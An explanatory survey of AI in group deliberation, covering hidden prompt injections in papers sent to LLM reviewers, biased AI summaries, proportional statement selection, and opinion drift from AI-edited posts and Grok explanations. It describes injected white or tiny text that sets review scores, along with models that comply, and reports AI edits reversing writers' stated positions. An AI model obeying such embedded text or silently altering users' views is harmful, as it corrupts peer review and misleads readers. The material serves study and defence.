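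In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), Zhu, Xiong and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 15.8% of reviews for ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, were AI-assisted. If each of a paper's three reviewers independently had that chance of using AI, about 40% of papers would get at least one AI-assisted review. The chance that a hidden instruction reaches a chatbot is lower, because some reviewers only use AI to improve the wording of their reviews.

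*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) assumes a careless reviewer who copies whatever the model produces. Keuper had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024. Each model reviewed the papers with no injection, with a short injected instruction to give high scores, and with one to give low scores. For seven of the models, the table gives the percentage of reviews that rated the paper a borderline accept or better.

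| Model | No injection | Asked for high scores | Asked for low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 100 | 0 |
| Mistral Medium | 99 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98 | 99 | 47 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 17 | 13 |
| Qwen3 32B | 12 | 14 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Human reviewers gave such ratings 43% of the time. Several models rated papers so highly without any injection that a request for high scores could hardly raise their ratings. The request for low scores shows more clearly how much the injected text controlled the ratings, although an author would have no reason to use it on their own paper.

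The three models that barely reacted to the injection were also bad at the task. Between 56% and 70% of their ratings were numbers that weren't on the form, such as 4. Keuper suggests that a model may be easier to manipulate because it follows instructions precisely. Flash-Lite only partly fits this explanation, since 56% of its ratings were also invalid, yet the injection halved its acceptance rate.

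This experiment put the injection in plain text just before the paper. A hidden injection can work only if it is included when the PDF is converted to text. Keuper tested this separately and found that ChatGPT and some standard PDF readers extracted white and tiny text, while Gemini's website and a reader that worked from page images did not. The same hidden sentence could therefore work or fail depending on how the reviewer uploads the paper.

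Zhu and colleagues also used GPT-5-mini, on 1,441 papers from two earlier conferences, but found a much milder effect. General instructions to be positive raised ratings only modestly and left the lists of strengths and weaknesses largely unchanged. Instructions aimed at particular fields of the review form worked better, changing both the ratings and the listed weaknesses.

Since both studies used the same model, the difference must come from how they used it. Zhu and colleagues told the model to be critical and gave it a reference paper for every possible score. It was supposed to award a score only if the new paper was at least as good as the reference for that score. Keuper's prompt described the conference's high standards but included no reference papers. The injections also differed in position and wording.

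The measures also differ in sensitivity. On ICLR's scale, 5 is a borderline reject and 6 a borderline accept, so raising every 5 to a 6 would greatly increase Keuper's acceptance rate but add at most one point to the average rating. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because the request for low scores cut GPT-5-mini's acceptance rate from 54% to zero. Neither study varied these features one at a time, so the reference papers look like a promising but unproven safeguard.

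Even a single manipulated review can matter. If three reviewers would each have given a paper a 5 and a hidden instruction raises one score to 8, the average becomes 6. If two of the reviewers use the same chatbot, the instruction may raise both their scores, and the editor will think they seem to agree independently.

### Conference rules

Keuper reports that ICLR explicitly forbids manipulative injections for its 2026 conference. However, Zhu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many conferences and publishers did not explicitly treat hidden instructions as misconduct or as a reason to reject a paper without review.

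Rules for reviewers are more common. According to Keuper, most venues forbid pasting in a careless AI review, but violations are hard to prove. The human-computer interaction conference CHI cautions against using language models in peer review, and its parent organisation, the ACM, warns that uploading an unpublished paper can breach confidentiality. Other venues, including the AI conference AAAI, have been experimenting with official AI-assisted reviewing.

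Some commentators justify hidden instructions as self-defence against reviewers who break these rules. That argument would be stronger for a harmless instruction, such as a request to include an unusual word, which could expose a copied review without changing its verdict. An instruction to praise the paper benefits the author whether or not anyone discovers the reviewer's misconduct.

Conferences have an advantage over public consultations because they can compare the text stored in a file with the text visible on the page, and authors have few good reasons to put instructions to reviewers in white type. Visible text is harder to judge. Gudiño and colleagues, for example, print their injections in an appendix, so a filter that rejected every paper containing such text would also reject research on how to stop injections.

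## Minority views lost in AI summaries

A summary can misrepresent a group even when every participant is honest and nobody hides instructions to the model in the text. Suppose 300 people each write 50 words about a policy and a language model reduces them to 200 words, one for every 75 submitted. If the model divided that space proportionally, a view held by nine people would get six words, enough to mention the view but not to explain it. Someone who reads only the summary can't tell what the model left out.

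A request for a "fair" summary doesn't specify what the model must keep. *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation* (2024) applies a proportional rule, under which if 70% of a set of tweets lean left and 30% lean right, the summary should have the same proportions, and an even split would be unfair. But an editor who wants the best arguments on each side might prefer the even split. In *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) describe ten people, nine of whom share an opinion while one holds the opposite. Two statements of equal length would cover everyone's view but make the group look evenly divided. Unless the convener states a rule, the model decides how much weight each side gets, and nobody can show that its decision was wrong.

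The model's own leanings can also affect the result. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026), a GPT model wrote common-ground statements for simulated voters. Its statements on abortion did well when the voters were politically mixed. When the voters were all conservative, its statements were on average worse than one picked at random from the voters' own, even though the model had read 20 of those. A language model also played the voters, so the experiment shows a mismatch between AI-written statements and AI-simulated voters, and real conservatives might react differently.

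### A large test of deliberation summaries

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested summaries on a much larger scale, with real opinions. The researchers wrote ten questions, on subjects such as tariffs, vaccination and tipping, and collected 300 opinions on each from people in the United States. Five language models wrote 750 summaries of different-sized samples of these opinions.

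Another 4,500 people then judged the summaries, six to each. Every judge first wrote their own opinion on the question, then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on four dimensions:

- representativeness, or how well it reflected the judge's own perspective
- informativeness
- neutrality
- policy approval, or whether the judge would want policymakers to use it

The judges had not contributed to the summaries they rated, so a judge with an unusual view might give a low rating because nobody in the sample had expressed that view, rather than because the model left it out.

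To score more summaries than people could read, the researchers trained a small model on 3,600 of these judgments. It predicts the four ratings from a question, one person's opinion and a summary. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's judgments, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model, but still left roughly three quarters of the variation unexplained. The trained model's ranking of the five original models for representativeness had a correlation of 0.60 with the human ranking. A random ordering of five models would match the human ranking at least that closely about one time in six.

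The researchers used this judge to compare 18 models, all from 2025 or earlier, and to check whether minority opinions scored lower on representativeness. To identify minority opinions, they collected 1,000 new opinions for each of two of the questions and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. They also used software to find opinions whose content was unlike the others'.

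The judge's scores from 0 to 1 cover eight points on a stretched version of the original five-point rating scale, so a gap of 0.1 equals 0.8 points on the original scale.

| Minority group | Gap in judge's score | Gap in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Self-described, tariffs | Up to 0.08 | Up to 0.64 |
| Self-described, how AI has changed your life | About 0.02 | About 0.16 |
| Unusual content, tariffs | 0.03 | 0.24 |
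| Unusual content, how AI has changed your life | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Unusual content, all ten questions | 0.031 to 0.040, depending on the model | 0.25 to 0.32 |
| Randomly chosen people, all ten questions | About 0.001 | About 0.01 |

The gap is modest but consistent, and choosing a different model would barely change it. However, it doesn't directly measure how well summaries represent the smaller side in a dispute. On tariffs, the software looked for unusual opinions separately among people who expected good effects, bad effects or neither, so it flagged people with uncommon reasons, including some on the larger side. On the AI question, it flagged one person who used AI to help ferment kombucha, which a summary of 1,000 opinions can reasonably omit.

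The self-described minority overlaps by less than 10% with the minority the software identified. It includes people who wrote that they weren't sure about tariffs, which isn't a rare position.

If a summary gives each view space in proportion to its support, we should expect some gap, because people whose view gets a tenth of the space will usually think it is less well covered. The judge may also be less accurate on unusual opinions because it saw few of them in training, and the comparison with random groups can't rule this out. A more direct test would have a model summarize opinions in known proportions, such as 80 for a policy and 20 against, and measure how much of each side's case the summary keeps.

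The study also doesn't compare the models with human summarisers, who also have to leave things out. In a related comparison using simulated lawmakers, whose views came from legislative records, Gudiño-Rosero found that short AI-written statements covered more of the range of opinion within a party than the party's own press releases did. The advantage varied across the political spectrum. Press releases are an easy standard to beat, because a party usually writes them to look united.

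### The number and order of comments

Summaries improved as the models read more opinions, but stopped improving at about 100. A convener who collects 300 opinions instead of 100 may therefore not get a better summary, even though the larger sample contains more of the rare views.

The 2025 study found no consistent effect of comment order on how well summaries represented each comment. It tested two models on lists of 500 and 1,000 comments, and comments near the top were no better represented than those further down. However, the study's introduction lists order bias among its findings, and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) repeats that claim.

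Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, found an effect of input order with longer texts. Ma had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 40 sets of three news articles about abortion (one supportive, one neutral and one opposed), with each set presented in all six possible orders. The summaries were slightly closer in meaning to whichever article came first. Measures of shared wording and factual consistency showed no reliable difference.

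These results are compatible, since the first of three articles may influence how a summary is framed in a way that the first of 1,000 comments can't. A convener who summarises a few long submissions, such as those from organisations, could run the model several times with the submissions in different orders and compare the summaries.

### A guarantee for groups that agree

A convener who publishes a short list of statements instead of one summary can replace a vague request for fairness with a precise rule. One such rule, justified representation, comes from the theory of electing committees. If $n$ people take part and the list has $k$ statements, then in any group of at least $n/k$ people who all support the same statement, at least one member must support a statement on the list.

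Suppose software picks five statements to represent the views of 100 people. Sixty want to close a high street to cars, 20 want to close it only at weekends and 20 want to leave it open, and everyone supports only statements of their own position. If the software picks the five most popular statements, all five could be versions of closing the street completely, and 40 people would support none of them. This list would violate justified representation, which requires that whenever 20 or more people all support the same statement, at least one of them supports a statement on the list.

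It would still allow a list with three statements for leaving the street open and one for each of the other positions. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) introduced balanced justified representation to prevent this. Each statement must be matched to an equal share of the people, here 20. If 20 or more people all support some statement, at least one of them must be matched to a statement they support. In the example, the list must have three statements for closing the street, one for weekends and one for leaving it open.

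The guarantee covers only groups of at least 20 people who agree on a statement, so a group of 19 has no claim. Neither do 20 people who all dislike the plan but can't agree on any one statement. The convener sets the minimum group size by choosing the length of the list. If the list has four places instead of five, a group needs 25 members, and both of the smaller groups lose their claims.

An attacker with fake identities can exploit the same arithmetic. If 25 fake participants join the 100 real ones, the threshold for five places rises to 25. The fakes then have a claim to a place, while the two genuine groups of 20 no longer do. The attacker would have needed 101 fakes to win a majority vote against all 100 real people.

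### Letting a language model write the statements

Committee rules normally choose from a fixed set of candidates. Fish and colleagues call their approach generative social choice because it also considers statements that nobody has written yet. A language model predicts how each participant would rate any statement, and it writes new ones that a group might support. For 100 people and five places, the process works as follows:

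1. Find the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible.
2. Add it to the list, and set aside the 20 people who rate it highest.
3. Repeat with the remaining people until the list has five statements.

If the model does both jobs perfectly, the process guarantees balanced justified representation. To see why, suppose 20 people would all rate some missing statement at least 5 out of 6, but each is matched to a statement they rate below 5. At the start of the round in which the process set aside the first of them, all 20 were still present, so it could have chosen the missing statement, whose 20th-highest rating was at least 5. The statement it chose must have had a 20th-highest rating at least as high, so everyone set aside in that round rated it 5 or more. This contradicts the assumption that the first person set aside rated their statement below 5.

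The proof covers every possible statement, including ones that no participant thought of. The proof is harder to apply when there are too many participants for a model to read at once. Fish and colleagues prove that if the model could write for at most 16 of the 100 people at a time, no process could guarantee even ordinary justified representation. But if people's preferences follow some pattern, a random sample is enough, and the sample doesn't have to grow with the population.

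Everything else depends on how well the model performs. In August 2024, Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents about abortion policy and used GPT-4o to produce five statements from their answers. GPT-4o's predictions of people's ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time.

A second group of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each statement so that average ratings were as high as possible. Of the 100, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When GPT-4o wrote a list of statements in one step instead, the figure was 78. The difference is small for samples of this size, and American opinion on abortion is so familiar that a model may be able to cover it with little help.

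### When the predictions are wrong

The proof no longer holds once the model makes mistakes, but Boehmer and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee. Suppose every prediction is within one point of the truth, and the model's statements attract at least half as much support as the best possible ones. In the example, the guarantee then protects groups of 40 instead of 20, and only if another statement would leave every member more than two points better off. The loss can reach two points because the model may underrate the statement a group wants by one point and overrate the statement it gets by one point. Boehmer and colleagues also prove that no process can avoid this doubling.

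An average error of 0.93 points doesn't satisfy the one-point assumption, because many individual errors will exceed one point. The errors may also be systematic. If a model overestimates how much religious participants would like a moderate statement, the process will match those participants to the statement and record them as well represented.

Boehmer and colleagues built a practical version, PROSE, and tested it on drug reviews and on Polis comments about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. For 41 participants in Bowling Green, average satisfaction with PROSE's statements was 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 3.06 for a list written from a single prompt. However, GPT-4o both wrote the statements and supplied the satisfaction scores, so this test can't detect a bias that affects both.

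Both papers acknowledge that an attacker could also use prompt injection to influence the statements or the predictions. The proof also does not protect against exaggeration, because it concerns the views people report, whether or not they are sincere.

For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest letting participants vote on the model's list alongside statements by other participants. The convener would adopt the list only if none of those statements revealed a large group that the list had ignored. This would catch many of the model's errors, whatever their cause, but only where a participant had written a suitable statement. It would not stop fake participants from voting.

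### Choosing among real comments

A convener who doesn't trust a model to write statements can publish a selection of participants' own comments. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compares ways of making that selection, using discussions about protest on Remesh, a platform where people write comments and vote on some of each other's. It counts a person as unrepresented if they approved none of the selected comments. The results below are for the two questions on which a random selection of five comments left more than 20% of people unrepresented.

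| Method | What it looks for | Result for short lists |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | The most approvals | No better than random selection at representing people, and sometimes worse |
| Bridging | High approval in every political group | Better than engagement, with the most widely accepted comments |
| Diversity | Comments that cover the whole range of opinion | Least repetition, but no guarantee for large groups |
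| Justified representation | A comment for each large agreeing group | Far fewer people unrepresented |
| Balanced version | The same, with equal shares for each comment | Similar |
| Balanced version with diversity | The same, while avoiding near-duplicates | Usually the fewest unrepresented with two or three comments |

Choosing the most popular comments represents people poorly because those comments tend to appeal to the same people. With longer lists, the diversity method sometimes represented more people than justified representation did.

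This selection also relies on predicted votes, because each participant voted on only a few comments and Remesh used a model to fill in the rest. Hafid and colleagues found similar patterns in complete voting data from a virtual UK citizens' assembly, which suggests that the predictions did not create the result. However, their versions of the rules are approximations, so the rules don't guarantee representation in every case.

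Bridging requires data on people's politics, and here participants reported their own. An attacker could register some accounts as very liberal and others as very conservative, then have all of them approve the same comment. That would take less work than building false rating histories on Community Notes.

### Should a summary look for common ground?

A list that reflects a group's divisions may be of little use to a council that has to make one decision. The council might learn more from a statement that most people can accept, which the Habermas Machine is designed to write. But the majority's favourite statement could be mistaken for common ground even when a minority finds it intolerable.

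Chooi and colleagues define common ground in a way that gives minorities a veto in proportion to their size. If 30% of the voters all prefer more than 70% of the possible statements to a given one, they can block it. A larger group can block a statement by agreeing on fewer alternatives. The Habermas Machine's voting rule, the Schulze method, offers no such protection. Tessler and colleagues found that minorities influenced the machine's statements, but Chooi and colleagues point out that this was an average across groups, not a guarantee for each one.

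In one example, 99 of the 100 candidate statements are neutral and interchangeable, and the other insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze method picks it, because the method ignores how many versions of the neutral statement there are. The veto rule lets the minority block the insult because its members prefer the other 99 statements. But the veto rule does count near-copies, so whoever supplies the statements can affect who has a veto. An attacker might fill the pool with versions of one proposal so that its opponents no longer have enough preferred alternatives to block it.

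In simulations with politically mixed voters, the Schulze method rarely violated the veto by much. Chooi and colleagues add the percentage of voters who object to the chosen statement and the percentage of statements those voters all prefer to it. The violation is the amount by which the sum exceeds 100%. On abortion, the average excess was about 1 percentage point for the Schulze method and 0.1 for a rule designed around the veto. When the GPT model wrote a statement after reading 20 of the voters' statements, the average excess was about half a point for mixed voters but 23 points for conservative ones. An excess of 23 points would occur, for example, if 60% of voters all preferred the same 63% of statements to the model's.

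Other critics object to making agreement the goal. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the Habermas Machine "overemphasises the desirability of agreement" and reduces people to writing and rating opinions in private. Henrik Skaug Sætra, in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, calls it a potential "consensus machine". He points out that Tessler and colleagues measured agreement and support for the statements but not whether participants came to trust or respect each other. People may also scrutinise a statement less if they assume an AI is neutral.

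These criticisms apply most strongly if the machine replaces discussion. A group that has already argued face to face could still use the machine to draft a statement, and members who dislike the result can vote against it. But the vote only compares statements, so members can't use it to show that they would rather record a disagreement.

In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) takes another goal, meta-consensus, from deliberation research. People reach meta-consensus when they understand how each other's reasons lead to their conclusions, even if they still disagree. In the high street example, a shopkeeper and a cyclist might agree that the dispute is about deliveries and road safety, and still vote differently. Researchers can measure meta-consensus by checking whether pairs of people who weigh the reasons similarly also rank the options similarly. A list of positions with their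 reasons would preserve this understanding, which a single compromise statement could hide.

A convener could publish both a common-ground statement and a proportional list, clearly labelled. If there is room for only one, the convener should choose the type before seeing the results. Otherwise, they could publish the common-ground statement when it favours their policy and the proportional list when it doesn't, without changing the model's text.

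## How small AI edits can shift opinion across a network

A group's opinion can change as people read each other's posts, adjust their views and post again, even if no one collects votes or writes a joint statement. AI now alters some of what they read. For over two years, until 2026, LinkedIn offered a button that rewrote users' posts. X's "Explain this post" feature uses the chatbot Grok to add context to what someone else wrote. Readers of an edited post never see the original draft, so they can't check the edit the way a convener can check an AI summary against the opinions that went into it.

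Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, measured the slant in AI-edited posts and calculated how it would spread among people who influence each other. They also tested whether a platform can control the slant through its instructions to the AI.

### What happens to an improved post

The human-written texts came from two public datasets. SemEval-2016 contains Twitter posts about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. The UKP corpus contains single sentences from the web about abortion, cloning, the death penalty, gun control, marijuana legalisation, the minimum wage, nuclear energy and school uniforms. Abortion appears in both, so together they cover 13 topics.

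Nine language models improved the Twitter posts and turned the UKP sentences into posts. Eight had downloadable weights, and the ninth was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Every model had instructions to keep the writer's voice and meaning.

Five classifiers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing it with the average of the human texts on each side. The score is the weighted average of their confidence that the text is in favour. Together, the classifiers put about 90% of the UKP sentences and 87% of the Twitter posts on the correct side. The bias of an edit is the edited text's score minus the original's.

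The score measures confidence, so making a vague post clearer will move its score toward 0 or 1 even if the opinion is no stronger. But the researchers used equal numbers of posts from each side, so if the edits had only made posts clearer, the two sides' scores would have moved apart and the average would have stayed about the same.

Edits by Google's Gemma 3 12B shifted the average toward "in favour" on five of the six Twitter topics and toward "against" on atheism. The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026) reports that different models leaned in similar directions, toward gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and against atheism and the death penalty.

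These results leave out edits that moved a post to the opposite side, because a user would be unlikely to publish them. Tsirtsis and colleagues report those separately, as a percentage of the posts that started on each side:

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B, against to in favour | Gemma 3 12B, in favour to against | GPT-5.6 Luna, against to in favour | GPT-5.6 Luna, in favour to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
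| Feminism | 60.8 | 0.4 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Climate change | 56.7 | 6.4 | 14.9 | 0.6 |
| Gun control | 31.6 | 0.2 | 20.8 | 0.6 |
| Donald Trump | 7.7 | 7.9 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Atheism | 1.3 | 19.3 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Death penalty | 0.3 | 21.8 | 1.6 | 11.2 |

GPT-5.6 Luna reversed fewer posts, mostly in the same direction as Gemma, though not on atheism.

Political leanings may explain only part of this. One Twitter user wrote that ice cracking in summer was "SO ALARMING" and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. The edit treated the sarcasm as sincere and ended with a call for climate action. The models may also tend to make text more upbeat, since Gemma's edits raised the average score for both Clinton and Trump.

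To check the scoring, the researchers told Gemma to support conservative views. As they strengthened the instruction, its slant in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed. The scores therefore respond to a real change in slant. But classifiers that wrongly scored cheerful posts as supportive could pass the same check, so having people rate the posts too would help.

The researchers also asked the models to write their own statements on each topic. The opinions in those statements had a correlation of 0.41 with the bias in the edits, so they account for only about 17% of its variation. On atheism, the models' own statements were favourable, but their edits tended to shift text against it. A developer who tests a model's politics only by asking for its opinions could miss a bias like this.

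### The AI as an invisible neighbour

To calculate how such a bias might spread, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a model of social influence that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. In each round, everyone forms a new opinion by averaging their original opinion with the opinions they see around them:

$$x_i(t+1)=\lambda_i x_i(0)+(1-\lambda_i)\sum_j W_{ij}\,f(x_j(t))$$

- $x_i(t)$ is person $i$'s opinion in round $t$, from 0 to 1, and $x_i(0)$ is their original opinion.
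- $\lambda_i$ is the person's stubbornness, the weight they give to their original opinion.
- $W_{ij}$ is the share of person $i$'s attention that goes to neighbour $j$. Each person's shares add up to 1.
- $f$ turns a neighbour's real opinion into the one that others see after the AI has edited it.

In the simplest version, every edit pulls opinions toward a single point:

$$f(x)=mx+(1-m)v$$

Here $v$ is the one opinion that the AI leaves unchanged, and $m$, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the writer's own opinion keeps. Putting this into the first formula gives

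$$x_i(t+1)=\lambda_i x_i(0)+(1-\lambda_i)m\sum_j W_{ij}x_j(t)+(1-\lambda_i)(1-m)v$$

The three weights, $\lambda_i$, $(1-\lambda_i)m$ and $(1-\lambda_i)(1-m)$, add up to 1. The last term is what an additional neighbour with opinion $v$ would contribute, so Tsirtsis and colleagues call the AI an "invisible neighbor". Everyone in the network has this neighbour, and its opinion stays at $v$ whatever anyone else writes.

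For example, let everyone start at 0.5, with stubbornness 0.2, $m=0.9$ and $v=0.8$. One edit makes an opinion of 0.5 look like

$$0.9\times 0.5+0.1\times 0.8=0.53$$

Since everyone is identical, they all hold the same opinion $x$ in every round, and the next round's opinion is

$$0.2\times 0.5+0.8\times(0.9x+0.08)=0.164+0.72x$$

Starting from 0.5, this gives 0.524, then 0.541, then 0.554. The increases get smaller because people's original opinions pull them back harder the further they move. Opinions stop changing when $x=0.164+0.72x$, so

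$$x=\frac{0.164}{0.28}\approx 0.586$$

A single edit shifts an opinion by 0.03, but the network ends up about 0.086 higher, nearly three times as much. The shift grows because people write their next posts from opinions that have already moved, and the AI edits those posts too.

Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that when everyone is equally stubborn and exerts as much influence in total as they receive, the average shift is the bias of a single edit multiplied by

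$$\frac{1-\lambda}{1-m(1-\lambda)}$$

The multiplier in the example is $0.8/0.28\approx 2.86$, but a network can also weaken a bias. With $m=0.9$, the multiplier falls below 1 once people give their original opinions more than about 47% of the weight. If they gave them 60%, the group would end up at only about 0.519.

The AI also cannot push this group beyond its own position. Even if people gave their original opinions almost no weight, they would end up near 0.8.

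### Simulations on real networks

The researchers then simulated the process on part of Twitter's real network, with 81,306 users and about 1.8 million follower connections. They replaced the straight-line formula with curves fitted to Gemma's actual edits. In the main simulations on abortion, they gave 40% of users artificial starting opinions around 0.75 and the rest around 0.25, and set the average stubbornness to 0.3.

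Without AI, the average opinion stayed on the "against" side, but it moved toward "in favour" as more users had the AI edit their posts. Topics with more strongly biased edits had larger shifts in the direction of the bias. Results were similar on networks from Facebook and Google Plus.

When 60% of users adopted the AI, the long-run shift in opinion was up to 8.9 times the average bias from a single round of edits. That was the largest ratio across many combinations of stubbornness and starting opinions, so it isn't typical. In the linear version of the model, a ratio of 8.9 is possible only if people give their original opinions less than about a tenth of the weight. Even with a high ratio, the shift can be small if the bias from a single round is tiny.

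The simulated shift was largest when opinion was almost evenly split and the AI favoured the smaller side. The average opinion might then cross the midpoint.

If half of everyone's neighbours used the AI in the worked example, the group would settle at 0.55, a shift of 0.05. That is 58% of the shift under universal use, so halving adoption would reduce the shift by less than half. People who never used the AI would move as far as those who did, because they would still read edited posts.

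An extended simulation let people's stubbornness and use of the AI change over time. People became less stubborn when those around them disagreed, and were more likely to stop using the AI when they held strong views. The researchers report that the average opinion moved further toward the AI's side when users with strong views gave up the tool more readily, and less far when people's stubbornness fell more readily. Both findings conflict with the main simulations, and the researchers don't explain them.

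### Would people accept the edits?

A slant can spread this way only if people publish the edited text. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues had 1,501 UK adults write paragraphs on political questions. The participants then received AI-written versions based on their ratings, notes or paragraphs, and could edit each version until it reflected their opinions. They changed only 23% of the AI versions, usually slightly, and preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time.

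The AI versions made the writers seem more extreme to readers, by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale. Most writers disliked the idea of AI making them seem more extreme, but warning writers about this in a second experiment did not reliably change how often they edited the AI text or preferred it. People with more at stake than these online volunteers might check more carefully.

Telling the AI to preserve the writer's position didn't reliably help either. A more effective method was to generate several versions and choose the one that software predicted would distort the writer's position least. This cut the exaggeration by 55%, but writers preferred the AI's text in only 49% of cases, down from 59%, which gives developers competing for users a reason not to use this method.

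These findings support the assumption that people accept edits, but they fit less well with the assumption that edits pull everyone toward one point. If an AI makes both sides sound more extreme, the average opinion of an evenly divided group may not move, even though the two sides would appear further apart.

In an experiment with 100 people, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*) found that extensive use of a language model increased the number of essays that took no side on whether money leads to happiness by nearly 70%. That resembles a pull toward 0.5, but participants chose how much to use the model, and undecided people may have relied on it more.

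An AI model can change a writer's argument even when asked only for corrections. Abdulhai and colleagues asked a model to fix only the grammar of an essay whose author thought that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks. The model returned a version in which the drawbacks did not outweigh the advantages.

The opinion model also leaves out any effect on the person who uses the tool, since only readers see the altered opinion. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments, with 2,582 participants in total, in which people who wrote with biased autocomplete suggestions moved toward the AI's position. Most didn't notice the bias, and warning them before or after did not reduce its influence. Writing with the suggestions shifted people's attitudes more than only reading them did. By leaving out this effect, the opinion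 model may underestimate the shift.

It also assumes that the AI's bias never changes, but developers replace models and rewrite instructions. If the AI disappeared from the worked example, the group would drift back toward 0.5, losing a fifth of the remaining shift in each round. This recovery depends on people never forgetting or abandoning their original opinions. Since a round has no fixed length, the formulas don't show whether any of these changes would take a week or ten years.

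Nobody has measured such a shift on a real platform. The closest evidence is another experiment by Röttger and colleagues, in which 7,996 people rated their agreement with political statements before and after reading a paragraph. AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than human-written ones did. The difference was 2.87 points where the AI had changed readers' impression of the writer a lot, and was not significant where that impression had changed little. The experiment shows that edited text can persuade readers, but not that the effect lasts or builds up as they influence each other.

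### Grok's explanations of abortion posts

An AI can also mediate between people by explaining to readers a post that its author wrote without AI help. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested X's "Explain this post" feature on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. They gave Grok the instructions X had published for the feature and asked it five times per post for three explanatory points. A second language model, GPT-5.4, then classified the resulting 1,170 claims as supporting abortion, opposing it or neutral.

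For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported it and 4% opposed it. Grok was an estimated 24 percentage points more likely to back a pro-life post than a pro-choice one (95% interval 9 to 38).

Differences between the two sets of posts might explain some of that gap. The next test largely avoided this problem by using the same posts throughout. X's instructions contain four guidelines for a good answer, and the researchers removed them one at a time. Only one made a significant difference to the imbalance, the guideline to give truthful and "based" insights (internet slang for being unafraid to go against accepted opinion), "challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", while remaining objective. Including it increased the gap in support by an estimated 20 points. Without it, neither the gap in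 support nor the smaller gap in opposition was statistically significant.

An operator can easily steer opinion this way, because changing a sentence in the instructions takes minutes, requires no retraining and affects every later explanation. The slanted claims needn't be false. GPT-5.4 judged which side each claim supported, not whether it was true, so an explanation could pass a fact-check and still be one-sided.

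The audit doesn't show that anyone at X intended the slant. The guideline doesn't mention abortion, and someone may have written it to make answers less predictable on every subject. Internal messages or test results could show whether the slant was bias or manipulation. An operator who discovered the slant by accident and kept the guideline because of it would also be manipulating the discussion.

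Even a deliberate change may not be company policy. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes a statement by xAI, Grok's developer, about an incident in May 2025. xAI said an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI then began publishing the instructions, which allowed outsiders to run this audit.

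Published instructions may not match the ones in use, though. xAI blamed one line of instructions for Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, but Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noticed that the line did not appear in the history of Grok's published instructions. Tsirtsis and colleagues also used Grok through xAI's service for developers rather than the button on X. The posts they studied were from 2016 and covered only one topic, so the same guideline might affect current posts on another topic, such as immigration, differently.

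### What EU law covers

Tsirtsis and colleagues, including the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, argue that neither of the European Union's main laws in this area clearly prohibits such biases. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they test them, but it is unclear whether they must test for slanted edits. Developers of the largest models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, though the researchers doubt that a slanted edit would count as one.

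The Act has stricter rules for AI intended to influence elections or voting. A button for improving posts has a different stated purpose, so those rules probably don't apply. A separate duty to disclose AI-generated text covers only text that informs the public on matters of public interest. It doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

The Digital Services Act looks more promising because it requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to address risks to civic discourse, elections and freedom of expression. Tsirtsis and colleagues think AI edits could create such risks. But they say nobody has yet established the causal link, so they can't predict how judges would rule.

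The platforms hold most of the data needed to establish whether small AI edits shift opinion across a network. The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to access some of this data to study systemic risks, but some researchers doubt that the EU will be able to enforce the law against large technology companies.

They also suggest that labelling all AI-generated content might make readers more critical, but say this needs testing. Warnings failed in the writing experiments, which is a reason for caution, but those warnings went to the people writing the posts, and readers might react differently.

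## AI facilitators in live group discussions

An AI facilitator joins a discussion while people are still making up their minds. It has no vote, but it can influence who speaks, which proposals people remember and when they stop talking. Software already does part of this job in real consultations. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) describes the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, where an automated moderator manages a visible speaking queue for rooms of 5 to 12 people and gives each speaker up to 45 seconds. Participants can check that the moderator follows the queue because they see whose turn comes next, but it is much harder to check a language model that decides when to speak and what to say.

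### Dividing money between charities

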